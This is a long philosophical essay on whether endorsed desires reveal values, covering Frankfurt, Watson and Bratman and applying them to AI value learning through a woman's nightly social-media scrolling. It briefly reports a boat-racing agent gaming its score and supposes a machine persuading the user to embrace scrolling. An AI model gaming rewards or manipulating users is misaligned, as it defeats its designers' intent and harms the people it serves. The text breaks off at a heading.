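# Identifying with One's Desires as a Test of What an Agent Values, and Its Use in Value Learning

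## The question: endorsed desires and acted-on desires

Identification, in the philosophy of action, is the relation in which an agent treats a desire as its own. A smoker who craves a cigarette and wishes the craving would go away has the desire but does not identify with it. Some philosophers use identification as a test of what a person values. By this test, the wish to be rid of the craving reveals much more about the smoker's values than the craving does. Others think the test gives too favorable a picture of people, and that what someone does year after year is better evidence. The dispute now matters in practice because researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, hope to build machines that learn values from people, who often have desires they wish they didn't have.

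A woman scrolls through a social media feed for two hours every night. When asked, she says she wants to spend only thirty minutes on it, and she wishes she didn't want to keep going. If an engineer gave a machine access to her phone and told it to learn her values and act on them, the machine could keep the feed interesting, because she returns to it every night. It could also close the app after thirty minutes, or try to weaken her desire to keep scrolling. Each of these could arguably count as what she wants.

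Many people have a similar conflict. According to Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, people who use social media spend more than two hours a day on it on average. In the economists' 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults, roughly 40 percent said they would like to cut their phone use by more than a fifth. A randomly chosen group got a tool for setting their own daily limits on each app. In that group, 89 percent chose to use it, and the group's social media use fell by 22 minutes a day. Combining the results with a model of how people choose, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31 percent of use, or 48 minutes a day. The woman's gap of ninety minutes is well above that average, though the estimate was more than 100 minutes for 13 percent of participants. They recruited participants through Facebook advertisements, and the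 sample does not represent the country. About 42 percent of participants wanted no change, so a machine that assumed everyone who scrolls secretly wants to stop would be wrong about many people.

### Some vocabulary

A first-order desire is a desire for something in the world or for some action. The woman's desires to keep scrolling and to spend less of the evening on her phone are both first-order. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as her wish not to feel the pull to scroll. Both terms come from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, and Pomona College's teaching notes on his 1971 paper introduce them with the smoker's case. Her wish matters because people can have conflicting first-order desires without having a second-order one. Someone torn between cake and a diet, for example, may have no opinion about which desire ought to prevail.

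To endorse a desire is to approve of having it and of letting it move one to act. Suppose the woman phones her sister because she misses her, and is glad to be someone who misses her sister. The desire that leads her to call is her acted-on desire, and she also endorses it. With the feed, she acts on a desire she does not endorse.

Psychologists use a related distinction. They call a thought or desire ego-dystonic when it clashes with a person's picture of who they are, as when a gentle parent has an intrusive thought of hurting the baby, and ego-syntonic when it fits that picture. Anorexia is the usual example of an ego-syntonic condition. *How well does Anorexia Nervosa fit with personal values?* describes how a person who prizes discipline may take severe dieting and the resulting low weight as proof that they have it. In *‘Terminal anorexia’*, a writer with experience of the illness objects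 to the label, arguing that nobody could live in harmony with something so distressing.

Neither word means quite the same as endorsement or its absence. Both describe whether a desire fits a person's self-image, which, as *Obsessionality & compulsivity* points out, is a product of the imagination and need not be true. The woman might think of herself as the kind of person who wastes her evenings. Her desire to scroll would then fit her self-image, but she could still wish to be rid of it.

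Akrasia, from the Greek for lack of self-control, is acting against one's own judgement of what is best to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) borrows an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin. At a college dinner, the ice cream is served in one segment per person, and a diner who is fond of ice cream takes two. The diner gives in to temptation "with calm and even with finesse", without being overpowered by it.

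Whether the woman is akratic depends on details that her screen time does not show. If at eleven at night she still judges that it would be better to stop, and she could stop, she is akratic. If by then she has persuaded herself that the evening is lost anyway, her judgement has changed and her action agrees with it. If she cannot put the phone down, her problem is compulsion. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare denied that akrasia ever happens. On his view, anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something does it if they can, so the woman either cannot stop or does not really think thirty minutes is better (perhaps she is repeating common advice about phones). The encyclopedia entry accepts that both kinds of case exist but doubts that they account for every apparent case of akrasia. That seems right, but if Hare were correct, a machine could infer her judgements from her conduct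 whenever she was able to act otherwise.

### Why a machine would have to learn values

Engineers could in principle write down what a machine should pursue, but in practice they are not very good at it. Soares, in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines a superintelligent machine told to cure cancer, and warns that it will follow its program, which may not match what anyone intended. Killing the patient would satisfy a carelessly written version of the goal. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes a real case in which an agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game kept circling to collect points and never finished the race. Value learning is an attempt to avoid such failures. Instead of writing the goal by hand, designers have the machine infer what people value and pursue that.

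The machine usually represents what it infers as a reward function, a rule that gives each state or action a number. In reinforcement learning, the designer supplies the rewards, and a program learns by trial and error to maximize their total. Value learning instead starts with evidence about a person and looks for rewards that fit it. A very crude reward function for the woman would have two entries, $R(30)$ for an evening with thirty minutes of feed and $R(120)$ for an evening with two hours of it, and the machine would have to infer which is larger.

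Choices are the most plentiful evidence of what people want. Platforms use click rates and viewing time to estimate what their users want, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the platform to a host whose guest keeps emptying a bowl of snacks. The guest may want more, or may hope that the host will move the bowl. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, note that inverse reinforcement learning assumes a person acts roughly optimally, which is a strong assumption about someone who says she is choosing badly. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, also worries that people care about far more than their actions can show. Still, behaviour can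 reveal a wish to be rid of a desire. Participants in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues were willing to pay an average of 4.20 dollars to keep the limit-setting tool for three more weeks.

Chatbot developers have relied heavily on ratings. People judge a system's answers, and a second model learns to predict those judgements and supplies the reward. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) recounts how annotators for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system of this kind, considered whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, and how the developers then reduced their verdicts to a single reward signal. The remaining source is people's own statements. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a system in which a language model talks with users to help them work out what they want, on the theory that preferences often form during reflection rather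 than existing beforehand.

None of this tells a machine what to do when the kinds of evidence disagree. A standard formula for turning comparisons into rewards, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ at

$$\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}}$$

Suppose a naive learner treats each evening on the feed as one comparison in favour of two hours, and each complaint as one comparison in favour of thirty minutes. In a week with seven evenings and one complaint, the best-fitting probability for two hours is 7/8, which makes $R(120)-R(30)$ equal to $\ln 7$, or about 1.9. The learner infers that she values the long evening, but only because she scrolls more often than she complains. If it asked her opinion every hour, it would infer the opposite. The formula does not determine how much a complaint should count against an evening.

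*Constructive Alignment* (2026) finds that these methods share the assumption that a single objective can represent a person's preferences and that its authority does not change over time. The woman's case casts doubt on at least the first part of that assumption. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and use preferences in their place. They built their sample by following citations from four well-known papers on training with human preferences or feedback, so it probably overstates how common this practice is across the whole field, but it does describe the part of the field that has shaped chatbots.

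### What a machine could align with

Gabriel distinguishes six things that people might mean when they say an AI system should be aligned with someone, mostly considering the case of one person and one machine. In the feed example, these meanings don't all require the same thing of the system.

| Target | What the machine does | The woman and the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | Opens the feed when she asks, and leaves it open until she says otherwise |
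| Expressed intentions | What she means it to do | Closes the feed after thirty minutes, if that was the plan when she opened it |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | Supplies two hours |
| Informed preferences or desires | What she would want if she were rational and well informed | Perhaps thirty minutes, perhaps none, perhaps more than she now says, if the feed turns out to be how she keeps her friends |
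| Interest or well-being | What is objectively best for her | Depends on what the feed does to her sleep, work and friendships |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society sees it | Depends on moral beliefs, such as what she thinks she owes her children in the evening |

Gabriel finds problems with nearly every row. Revealed preferences are observable, and economists have studied them for a long time, but people choose things that harm them out of ignorance or addiction, or because they give too little weight to the future. People who have been deprived may also learn to want less. Informed preferences remove some of these errors, but a machine cannot observe them directly, and a perfectly informed and logical person could still have terrible aims. Well-being is easier to gather evidence about, but stealing might benefit me without my being entitled to steal. Gabriel favours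 the last row because moral principles can combine the others, for example by leaving people free to direct their own lives within limits that protect everyone else, but admits that this leaves open whose principles to use.

The table has no separate row for plain endorsement. What the woman approves of wanting tonight falls somewhere between her expressed intentions and her informed preferences. It is more than a plan for the evening, since it includes a view about her own desires, but it does not take into account what she would think if she knew more.

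Some developers now include similar lists in the documents that guide their systems. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude models to attend to a person's immediate desires, deeper goals, unstated standards, autonomy and long-term wellbeing. It accepts reliance on the model that the person "would endorse on reflection", and it warns against media built to hold attention. If the woman swapped her feed for a chatbot and asked it at midnight for one more story, respecting her autonomy would conflict with protecting her wellbeing, and the document leaves the model to judge how to balance the two.

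### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Someone who asks what the woman "really wants" could be asking which desires are her own, which of them make up her values, or which of them a machine should serve. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

Austin's diner shows that a desire can be someone's own without that person valuing its object. The fondness for ice cream is as much the diner's own as any desire could be. Nobody else instilled it, and the diner may feel no shame about it. Yet it would be odd to list second helpings among the diner's values.

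A person's values also don't settle what a machine should do. Even if the machine knew for certain that the woman values short evenings, that alone would not entitle it to lock her phone, because she may want to manage the matter herself, and nobody may have given the machine that authority. Conversely, a household robot does nothing wrong by fetching the diner some ice cream, even though the diner merely likes it. Gabriel argues more generally that studying what people do or believe cannot by itself establish what ought to be done.

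Arguments about the feed can easily confuse whether the desire to scroll is her own with whether it should be satisfied. The desire may be part of her, but that gives a machine no reason to cater to it. Likewise, a good case for closing the app does not show that the desire is alien to her, meaning that she has it without identifying with it.

Six positions recur in the debate, and they do not all answer the same one of these questions. The endorsement view, which grows out of Frankfurt's account of identifying with a desire, holds that her values are the desires she approves of having and acting on. The judgement view holds that they are what she judges worth doing, or the policies she has settled on for running her life, even when she feels no wish to follow them. The conduct view holds that what she does when the choice is hers is the best guide to what she values. The whole-mind view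 holds that desires she disowns can be as much hers as the ones she approves of, because the part of her that approves is not all of her. The ideal-reflection view replaces her present opinions with what she would want or endorse if she had fuller information and thought more clearly. The weighted-synthesis view combines all her preferences, including her preferences about her preferences, into one set of values in which some count for more than others.

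## Frankfurt's account of identifying with a desire

The endorsement view takes its main ideas from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". Frankfurt proposed that persons differ from other creatures that have desires because persons also care which of their desires they act on. As far as he could tell, only human beings do this. Wanting and choosing could not set persons apart, because dogs want things too and some animals seem to think before they act.

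### Three addicts

Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the desire that gets someone to act. It need not be the desire the person planned to act on. If a man firmly intends to work all evening but goes out because his desire for company is stronger, the desire for company is his will.

People can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what craving felt like. The doctor wants to crave the drug but has no wish to take it, and he might lock it away before the craving arrives. He lacks a second-order volition, which is a desire that a particular first-order desire lead to action. Someone has a second-order volition when, for example, he wants his desire to concentrate on his work, rather than his other desires, to determine what he does.

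Frankfurt calls a creature with no second-order volitions a wanton. He counts animals and very young children as wantons, and he thinks adults are sometimes wanton about particular desires. A wanton may be clever and plan carefully how to satisfy a desire, but it never considers whether it wants to act on that desire. Frankfurt also denies that a wanton is a person. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call this a bit stipulative, since an adult human without second-order volitions would presumably still be a person. That objection seems fair, but a test of values needs only the distinction between having a view about one's desires and having none.

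Frankfurt illustrates this difference with three drug addicts who have the same physical addiction and always act on their craving.

Frankfurt's unwilling addict hates his addiction and fights it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one he acts on. Both desires are his in the sense that they occur in him. But by siding with the desire to refrain, he makes it more truly his own and withdraws from the craving. Frankfurt uses this to make sense of addicts' odd claim that the force driving them to the drug is not their own.

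The wanton addict may have the same two desires, for example if conditioning has given him an aversion to the drug. But he doesn't care which one he acts on, so neither is more his own than the other.

The willing addict is delighted with his condition. If the craving began to fade, he would do what he could to bring it back. He acts on the craving both because he is addicted and because he wants to act on it. Frankfurt concludes that he takes the drug freely and may be morally responsible for taking it.

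| Addict | Desire he acts on | Desire he wants to act on | Desire he identifies with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | The craving | The desire to refrain | The desire to refrain |
| Wanton | The craving | None in particular | Neither |
| Willing | The craving | The craving | The craving |

*Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* (2017) defends the view that the willing addict is responsible and the unwilling one is not. Some people don't accept this, since neither addict could have stopped. The paper agrees that the two equally lack control, but argues that they differ in whether their actions express who they are.

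All three men take the same drug again and again. A close observer could identify the unwilling addict by his attempts to quit, but the willing addict and the wanton might look exactly alike until the craving weakened. Then the willing addict would try to restore it, and the wanton would let it go. If these men have different values, as seems natural to think, then a record of what they took and when is not enough to identify those values.

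Frankfurt's later lectures contain an even better case for giving endorsement this importance. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) imagines having a sudden desire to kill his own beloved son, which revolts him. Some philosophers hold that any desire gives a person at least a weak reason to satisfy it. On their view, the father has a weak reason to kill the boy, but his reasons for wanting him alive are much stronger and outweigh it. Frankfurt finds this preposterous and holds that the father has no reason at all to kill his son. The desire does give the father a problem, because he has to decide whether to accept it and give it some place among his priorities, however low, or to give it none.

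For a machine that learns values, it matters whether such a desire gets a small weight or none. Some parents have intrusive thoughts like this many times a day, and a learner that weighed desires by how often they occur or how strong they feel would count them heavily. Frankfurt's account gives them no weight, however often they occur. It also fits how such parents see the matter, since they don't think they are balancing a wish to hurt the child against other things they want.

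### The regress

The trouble is that a second-order volition is itself just another desire. Gary Watson, whose rival account ties values to judgement, pressed this objection in 1975. Call a first-order desire $d_1$, a desire that $d_1$ should prevail $d_2$, a desire that $d_2$ should prevail $d_3$, and so on. If having $d_2$ is what makes $d_1$ the agent's own, then presumably $d_2$ has to be her own too. Suppose a woman wishes she were less ambitious, but regards that wish as a leftover from a strict upbringing and would like to be rid of it. It would be strange to let the wish decide whether her ambition is really hers. So the rule seems to be:

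$$d_n \text{ is hers only if she has a } d_{n+1} \text{ that is also hers.}$$

She now needs $d_2$, $d_3$ and so on without end to own $d_1$, and nobody has that many desires about anything. Frankfurt could drop the requirement that $d_2$ be her own, but he would then have to explain why a desire that isn't hers can make another desire hers merely by being about it. Watson thought that second-order desires only add to the desires competing inside her, and that she could be a wanton about those too.

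What Frankfurt needs is something that makes a desire hers and does not itself need her approval. Over three decades he tried several candidates.

Frankfurt anticipates the problem in the 1971 paper. He grants that the series of higher-order desires has no theoretical limit, and that only common sense and "a saving fatigue" keep people from extending it forever. But he thinks a person can stop without being arbitrary. A man who wants, without reservation, to act on his desire to concentrate on his work may be asked whether he also wants to want this. He can reply that the question does not arise, because his commitment is decisive and settles every higher level at once.

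The fact that people stop at some point does not explain what gives the stopping point its authority. Watson replied that if a decisive commitment just means refusing to move to a higher-order desire, it is arbitrary after all. If it means something more, then the commitment, not the second-order desire, gives the stopping point its authority. Frankfurt came to agree that something was missing. Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later described his talk of decisive commitment as "terribly obscure".

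In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), Frankfurt explains commitment as a decision. He compares it to checking a sum. Someone could always check the sum again, and then check that check, but he can sensibly stop once he is confident that further checks would give the same answer. Likewise, a person who has considered a conflict among her desires can decide where she stands when she expects that more reflection would not change her position. Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, stresses that Frankfurt means a decision made for a reason, which answers the charge of arbitrariness more directly than anything in the 1971 paper.

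Appealing to a decision is an improvement, because a decision is something a person does and doesn't then need her approval, as a desire can. But the comparison with arithmetic is imperfect. A column of figures has a correct total whether or not anybody adds it up, and the person checking the sum is confident about that total. If there is likewise a fact about which desire is hers, then her decision merely reports it, and Frankfurt still has to say what the fact consists in. If there is no such fact until she decides, it isn't clear what she is confident about. She might be predicting that she won't change her mind, but a stubborn person can correctly predict that about almost any decision.

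The same paper distinguishes two kinds of conflict between desires, and this distinction has lasted better than the reply to the regress. In the first kind, two desires compete only for priority. A woman who wants both to phone her sister and to finish a novel will have to put one off, but both desires remain fully hers. In the second, deeper kind, a person excludes a desire altogether, as an "outlaw", instead of ranking it lower. Someone who resolves to be kind, and finds in himself a wish to see a friend fail, rejects that wish rather than postponing it.

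"The Faintest Passion" (1992) contains a simpler answer. A person identifies with a desire if she is satisfied with having it as her own. Satisfaction is the absence of any tendency to change things, not a further attitude. Frankfurt calls such a person "wholehearted". She may still have to choose between things she wants, but she isn't divided about which of her desires she wants to act on.

The regress stops here because the absence of resistance is not a desire, so it makes no sense to ask for a further desire that approves of it. But Sayre-McCord and Smith report in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own* that many find this absence insufficient for identification, because a higher-order desire could go unchallenged and still be arbitrary or unrelated to what the person values.

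Suppose that after some years the woman who wishes she didn't want to scroll stops minding. She hasn't discovered anything good about the feed and is just tired of being annoyed with herself. She no longer resists the desire to scroll, so by this test she now identifies with it. Frankfurt seems content with that result, since in the 2005 lectures he writes that people can accept their desires "in weary resignation" as well as with enthusiasm. The only difference between her and a wanton, who would never have examined the desire, is that she examined it and let it stand.

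This is at least defensible as an account of what makes a desire the agent's own. Few people are enthusiastic about everything in themselves, and it would be odd if that made most of their desires alien. The view is much harder to believe as an account of what the agent values.

Frankfurt also came to think that desire was too limited a notion. In *The Reasons of Love* he calls it "heavily overburdened, and a bit limp", and adds the notions of caring and love. The 2005 lectures give the example of someone who idly wants to flick a crumb off the table. He is perfectly willing to act on the desire, but wouldn't miss it if it vanished. On Frankfurt's account, to care about something is to want to go on wanting it. A person who cares regards neglecting the desire as a lapse, and tries to revive it if it fades.

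Some caring is not up to the person at all. Frankfurt calls this volitional necessity. Parents generally cannot stop loving a child by deciding to, and there are things they cannot bring themselves to do to the child even though they have the strength and the opportunity. Scanlon retells one of Frankfurt's examples, from Trollope's novel *The Eustace Diamonds*. Lord Fawn thinks it would be a good idea to question an estate steward about the behaviour of his fiancée. When he tries, his whole nature revolts and he cannot go on. Frankfurt does not treat this as weakness. The revulsion is not against Fawn's will, and it reveals something that he cares about and that his plan ignored. (It is not very flattering to Fawn, who is mostly appalled at discussing such things with someone of a lower class.)

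Addiction is also something people cannot help, so Frankfurt has to distinguish it from love. He says that people submit to an addiction unwillingly, as to an outside force, whereas someone who loves wholeheartedly endorses the love and cannot help endorsing it. The regress therefore ends with a fact about what the person cannot stop caring about. Asking whether she approves of it adds nothing, because she cannot withdraw her approval either.

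But I doubt that this stops the regress in the right place. Both the lover and the addict are unable to stop. The lover is supposed to differ by identifying with his desire, but identification is what the theory was meant to explain. Necessity may explain why some identifications are so stable without explaining what makes them identifications. Jech makes a related complaint, that putting caring at the foundation of practical reason undermines Frankfurt's own account of identifying with some desires and dissociating from others. The willing addict is also a problem. Frankfurt's description of addiction fits the unwilling addict, who submits against his will, but the willing addict would take steps to revive a fading craving, so by the definition of caring he cares about it.

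Frankfurt admits that he simplifies by stipulating that the lovers in his lectures feel no ambivalence. Real people are often so conflicted that the most anyone can say is that part of them loves something and part of them does not. He has no rule for choosing between the parts of such a person, who can cut one part off from the other or live with the turmoil.

### Freedom, and then peace of mind

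Frankfurt's subject in 1971 was freedom. A person acts freely when she does what she wants to do, and her will is free when she can have the will she wants. Someone locked in a room without knowing it has lost some freedom of action, but her will may be as free as before. The unwilling addict lacks freedom of the will and suffers from the lack. The wanton also lacks it, but only because he has no preference about what his will should be.

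Scanlon reread Frankfurt's papers in sequence and noticed that their topic had shifted. In the early papers, Frankfurt asks when a desire belongs to a person in a way that makes her answerable for acting on it. In the later ones, he is more concerned with conflict within the will, and he treats wholeheartedness as good in itself, almost as a form of psychic health. By 2005 he draws on Spinoza, who thought the highest good people can hope for is a kind of acquiescence to oneself.

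This shift changes the verdict on the willing addict. In 1971 Frankfurt denied that the man's will was free, because the craving would have won whether or not he wanted it to. By the definition in the 2005 lectures, his will is free because he acts on the desire he wants to act on, with no conflict among his higher-order desires. Rostbøll argues in *Freedom as Satisfaction* that the early theory never settles whether free will requires that one could have avoided the will one has, or only that one is satisfied with it, and that this creates problems for the later replies to the regress.

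Scanlon also disagrees with Frankfurt about the nature of disowned desires, which bears on what to do with them. He quotes a later essay in which Frankfurt writes that passions such as jealousy and craving make no claims on people and work by "sheer brute force". Scanlon thinks most desires are not like this. He imagines being a schoolteacher who hates a pupil's father and wants to keep the girl out of a leading part in the school play. The teacher judges that the pleasure the father would take in her getting the part is no reason to deny it to her, but it still seems like one each time he thinks about the play. On this view, a rejected desire still involves a tendency to see something as a reason, so it does not work by brute force alone.

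If Frankfurt is right, a learning system can discard a disowned desire much like noise in the data. On Scanlon's view, the desire carries some information about how the person sees the world, even though she rejects it on reflection. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder go further and argue that such desires can be fully the agent's own. Scanlon's view seems closer to most people's experience of temptation, but it doesn't follow that the system should satisfy the teacher's spite, because the teacher has considered it and decided that it counts for nothing.

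### Why Frankfurt resisted a theory of value

Frankfurt did not think he had explained what it is to value something. Sayre-McCord and Smith note that he argues in his contributions to *Contours of Agency* (2002) against using the ownership of desires for that purpose. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, citing his reply to Watson, give his main point as that identifying with a desire means accepting it, and a person can accept a desire that she does not approve of or considers trivial.

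Signs of this appear as early as the 1971 paper, where Frankfurt concedes in a footnote that people may form second-order volitions capriciously, with no serious thought about what is at stake, and that these volitions are evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences. In the 2005 lectures, he adds that people recognise the value of many things they reasonably take no interest in, because those things have no place in their lives. I can think early music is valuable and never want to hear any. So thinking something valuable does not amount to caring about it, and accepting a desire does not amount to either.

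The endorsement view therefore borrows Frankfurt's structure but requires approval, where he requires only acceptance. The structure is still worth using, because the son, the crumb and the addicts are hard to describe properly without it. But anyone who wants to apply it to value learning has to supply several things that Frankfurt left out or never needed.

### What a value-learning theorist must add

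The theorist needs a way to get from accepted desires to values. Frankfurt's account of caring suggests asking how a person would react if a desire began to fade. If the woman stopped wanting to phone her sister, she would be troubled and might try to get the feeling back. If she stopped wanting to scroll, she would be relieved. She wouldn't notice losing her desire about the crumb. This is a better test than asking whether she accepts the desire. It also gives a sensible result for her resigned later self, who no longer resists the desire to scroll but wouldn't try to keep it if it faded.

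Frankfurt's account also implies that the willing addict values his drug. Frankfurt allows that the addict can be corrected if he misunderstands what the drug does, or if it conflicts with something he loves more. But Frankfurt thinks that once the addict understands the drug and himself as well as he can, there is nothing else to get right. A theorist who still wants to exclude the drug from the addict's values needs a standard from outside the addict's own will.

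The theorist also needs quantities. Suppose a learner represents someone's values with the reward function

$$R(x)=\sum_i w_i\,s_i(x),$$

where $s_i(x)$ is how far outcome $x$ satisfies desire $i$, and $w_i$ is how much that desire counts. Frankfurt's distinction between accepting a desire and making it an outlaw helps with one question, which is where to set $w_i=0$. About the remaining weights it says only that the person ranks what she accepts, and it does not say how far apart the ranks are. An engineer who has to trade an hour of the woman's sleep against a call to her sister will need some other source for the numbers.

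Even with the zeros, the formula leaves something out, because a second-order volition is about which desire a person acts on, not about outcomes in the ordinary sense. The unwilling addict wants to act on his desire to refrain. If a machine locks the drug in a cabinet, he stays sober, but he spends the night trying to break the lock, so his will is still the craving. He may be grateful in the morning, but he wanted to be someone who leaves an open cabinet alone. A formula that scores only whether he took the drug would give the same score in both cases. Similarly, the woman wanted both to scroll less and to stop wanting to scroll, so an app that shuts itself after thirty minutes gives her only the first.

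It is harder to find evidence that a person identifies with a desire. Frankfurt thinks people usually identify with their desires so effortlessly that they don't notice, and that they can also reject a desire without noticing. He also thinks people are often wrong about what they love, since the will is as real as anything outside them and doesn't depend on what they believe about it. So a learner cannot rely only on what people tell it to work out which desires they identify with. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, many participants wanted no change in their phone use. Some of them had presumably thought about it and were content, while others had never considered it. Frankfurt would call the second group wanton about their phones, but both groups gave the same survey answer.

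Finally, Frankfurt's account does not depend on where a desire came from. He thinks people take responsibility for their characters by identifying with parts of them now, whatever caused them, and that a harmonious will could come about through blind chance. In the 1971 paper he considers a willing addict whom somebody else addicted on purpose. He holds both people fully responsible for the result, and says the addict still takes the drug of his own free will. By the same reasoning, if a machine persuaded the woman to be wholehearted about scrolling for two hours a night, her desire to scroll would be as much her own as her love for her sister. A theorist who finds that unacceptable needs a further condition on how endorsement comes about.

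## Values as judgements or policies: Watson and Bratman

When people decide what to do, they usually ask which course of action is most worth taking, not which of their desires to be moved by. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, built an alternative to Frankfurt's account on this observation. Suppose the woman with the social media feed thinks a novel would be a better use of her evening. That judgement gives her a reason to read and a reason to want her desire to read to prevail over her desire to scroll. So she has a second-order volition, but it follows from her judgement about reading and has no special authority of its own.

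### Watson's two systems

Watson distinguishes two sources of motivation, a person's valuational system and her motivational system. The valuational system is the set of considerations that, combined with her factual beliefs, yields her judgements about what to do all things considered. The motivational system is the set of considerations that move her to act. The two must overlap a good deal, because valuing something involves wanting it. If she never felt any inclination to act on a supposed value, that would be evidence that she didn't hold it. But hunger, anger and lust can move her regardless of whether she values their objects. When they move her against her judgement, Watson says, she is obstructed by her own will, and she acts intentionally but not freely.

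He explains the difference with some elementary decision theory. An agent can score an action $a$ by its expected desirability,

$$D(a)=\sum_s p(s\mid a)\,v(s),$$

where $p(s\mid a)$ is the probability that the action leads to outcome $s$, and $v(s)$ is the value of that outcome. On a picture associated with David Hume, reason calculates the probabilities and the total but takes the values as given. Watson sides with Plato, for whom reason also settles how much each outcome is worth. Inverse reinforcement learning runs this calculation backwards from a person's actions. On Watson's account, what it finds describes her motivational system. It describes her values too only where she acts freely, and her actions alone do not reveal where that is.

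Some desires contribute nothing to $v$. Watson imagines a mother with a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Like Frankfurt's father, they give these outcomes no value. Lasting desires can also contribute nothing. Watson compares a man who chooses celibacy as the most fulfilling life for him with a man who believes his sexual desires are the devil's work. The first bears a loss because he gives up something he considers good for something better, while the second thinks he loses nothing. An observer might see no difference in how they live, but a machine that helped them abstain would cause a loss only to the first. The woman could be like either man, and her complaints about the feed don't show which.

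Even a desire the woman gives no value can make her miserable when it goes unsatisfied. Watson agrees that this gives her a reason to act, but only to get rid of the desire, and tranquillisers or a cold shower might do that as well as satisfying it would. If she is restless without her phone, a machine has some reason to relieve the restlessness, but no particular reason to do so by showing her the feed.

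None of this makes Watson hostile to appetite. People value a good dinner partly because they are hungry, and most would be sorry if tasteless capsules nourished them and took away their hunger for good. They judge it worthwhile to have the appetite as well as to indulge it. (Watson cites a report that H. G. Wells considered sex one of the two most important themes of his life, the other being a world society.)

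Finding out what a person's values are is harder. Watson identifies them with the principles and ends that she would put forward, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as defining a good and defensible life. He admits that most people have no such articulate conception, though they do have long-term aims they are willing to defend. He also describes two ways evaluative talk can mislead. A desire can colour someone's judgement while it lasts, so the woman may sincerely say at eleven at night that another hour would be worth it, and think at breakfast that this was nonsense. And someone raised to think divorce wicked may keep saying so, and feel guilty about leaving, long after he has stopped seeing any justification for staying married. Watson thinks his aversion to divorce is no more a value than hunger is. A learner that assumed all such statements express the speaker's values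 would be wrong about both people.

Watson thinks his account escapes the regress that troubled Frankfurt, because a person cannot step back from all her evaluations at once. If she rejects one, she does so because of another, and the rejected one stops being part of her standpoint. This is a good reason to think that she must have some evaluative standpoint, but a weaker reason to think that everything she does wholeheartedly must come from it.

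### Embracing what one does not think best

Watson came to share that worry. In "Free Action and Free Will" (1987), he called his earlier view too rationalistic. A person can throw herself into something because it is fun or thrilling, even though she does not judge it best. She thinks it a pity that it isn't the best thing to do, but she does it without compunction. Austin's diner, calmly eating a second helping of ice cream, may be an example. Such a person is not estranged from what she does, although her motivation does not match her judgement.

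Her lack of reservations suggests that she thinks the thrill good, and Watson allows that she may. But she need not see it as part of a general standpoint that she would defend, which is what Watson had identified with an agent's values in 1975. In *The Guise of the Good*, Velleman makes a related complaint about the agent in much philosophy of action, who does nothing intentionally unless he regards it as desirable. Velleman calls this agent "a square". The description fits Watson's original agent less well, since he can act on a desire whose object he thinks worthless, although he isn't free when he does.

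If Watson's later doubt is right, owning an action takes less than judging it best. In *The Minimal Approval Account of Attributability*, Gorman argues that an action is the agent's own, in the sense relevant to responsibility, only if she would on reflection approve, to some minimal degree, of being moved by the motive she acted on. Gorman argues that this account handles conditions such as addiction and Tourette syndrome better than theories that require the action to express a deeper self. Used as a test of values, though, it would count far too many desires as values. The woman probably approves to some minimal degree of wanting to know what her friends are doing, even on nights when she regrets the two hours.

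### Bratman's policies

Michael Bratman keeps the idea that a person governs herself from a standpoint, but he thinks her plans make up that standpoint. *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (Bratman 2000) begins with three features of adult human beings: they reflect on their motives, make plans and policies in advance, and see themselves as lasting through time and carrying projects to completion. A policy is an intention about a recurring kind of situation, such as the intention to lock the back door every night. Bratman calls policies about one's own reasoning self-governing policies. For example, a person may have a policy of giving weight to her desire to keep fit when she plans her week, or of giving none to her wish to get even with a colleague. Roughly, he holds that she identifies with a desire if she has a self-governing policy of treating it as a reason, none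 of her other self-governing policies conflicts with that one, and she does treat the desire as a reason.

Sayre-McCord and Smith describe two problems that Bratman thinks policies solve. People's desires and beliefs conflict, and people face more worthwhile options than they can take up. Judgements about what is good may not settle which of those options to choose. A teenager may think medicine and the cello are each worth a life's work, and further thought about their merits need not favour either. If she settles on medicine, she will give her wish to practise the cello less weight for years, without thinking music any less good than before. A list of her value judgements would not show this change in weight. Policies also help supply the weights missing from Frankfurt's account, because a person can decide how much a consideration should count as well as whether it should count.

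But a policy is an attitude too, and Bratman has to explain why it has more authority than a desire. He draws on John Locke, who explained a person's identity over time by psychological connections such as memory, and adds connections that run through intentions. The medical student enrols because of what she decided last year, and she buys an anatomy textbook because of what she intends to do in the spring. Her plans and policies create and sustain many of these connections. They help make her one agent from year to year, and Bratman thinks this entitles them to count as her standpoint. A craving could recur for just as long without organising what she does. Muckle (2023), in *Self-Governing Policies*, describes the view as reductive, because Bratman aims to explain agency using only attitudes and what they cause.

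### A policy kept with regret

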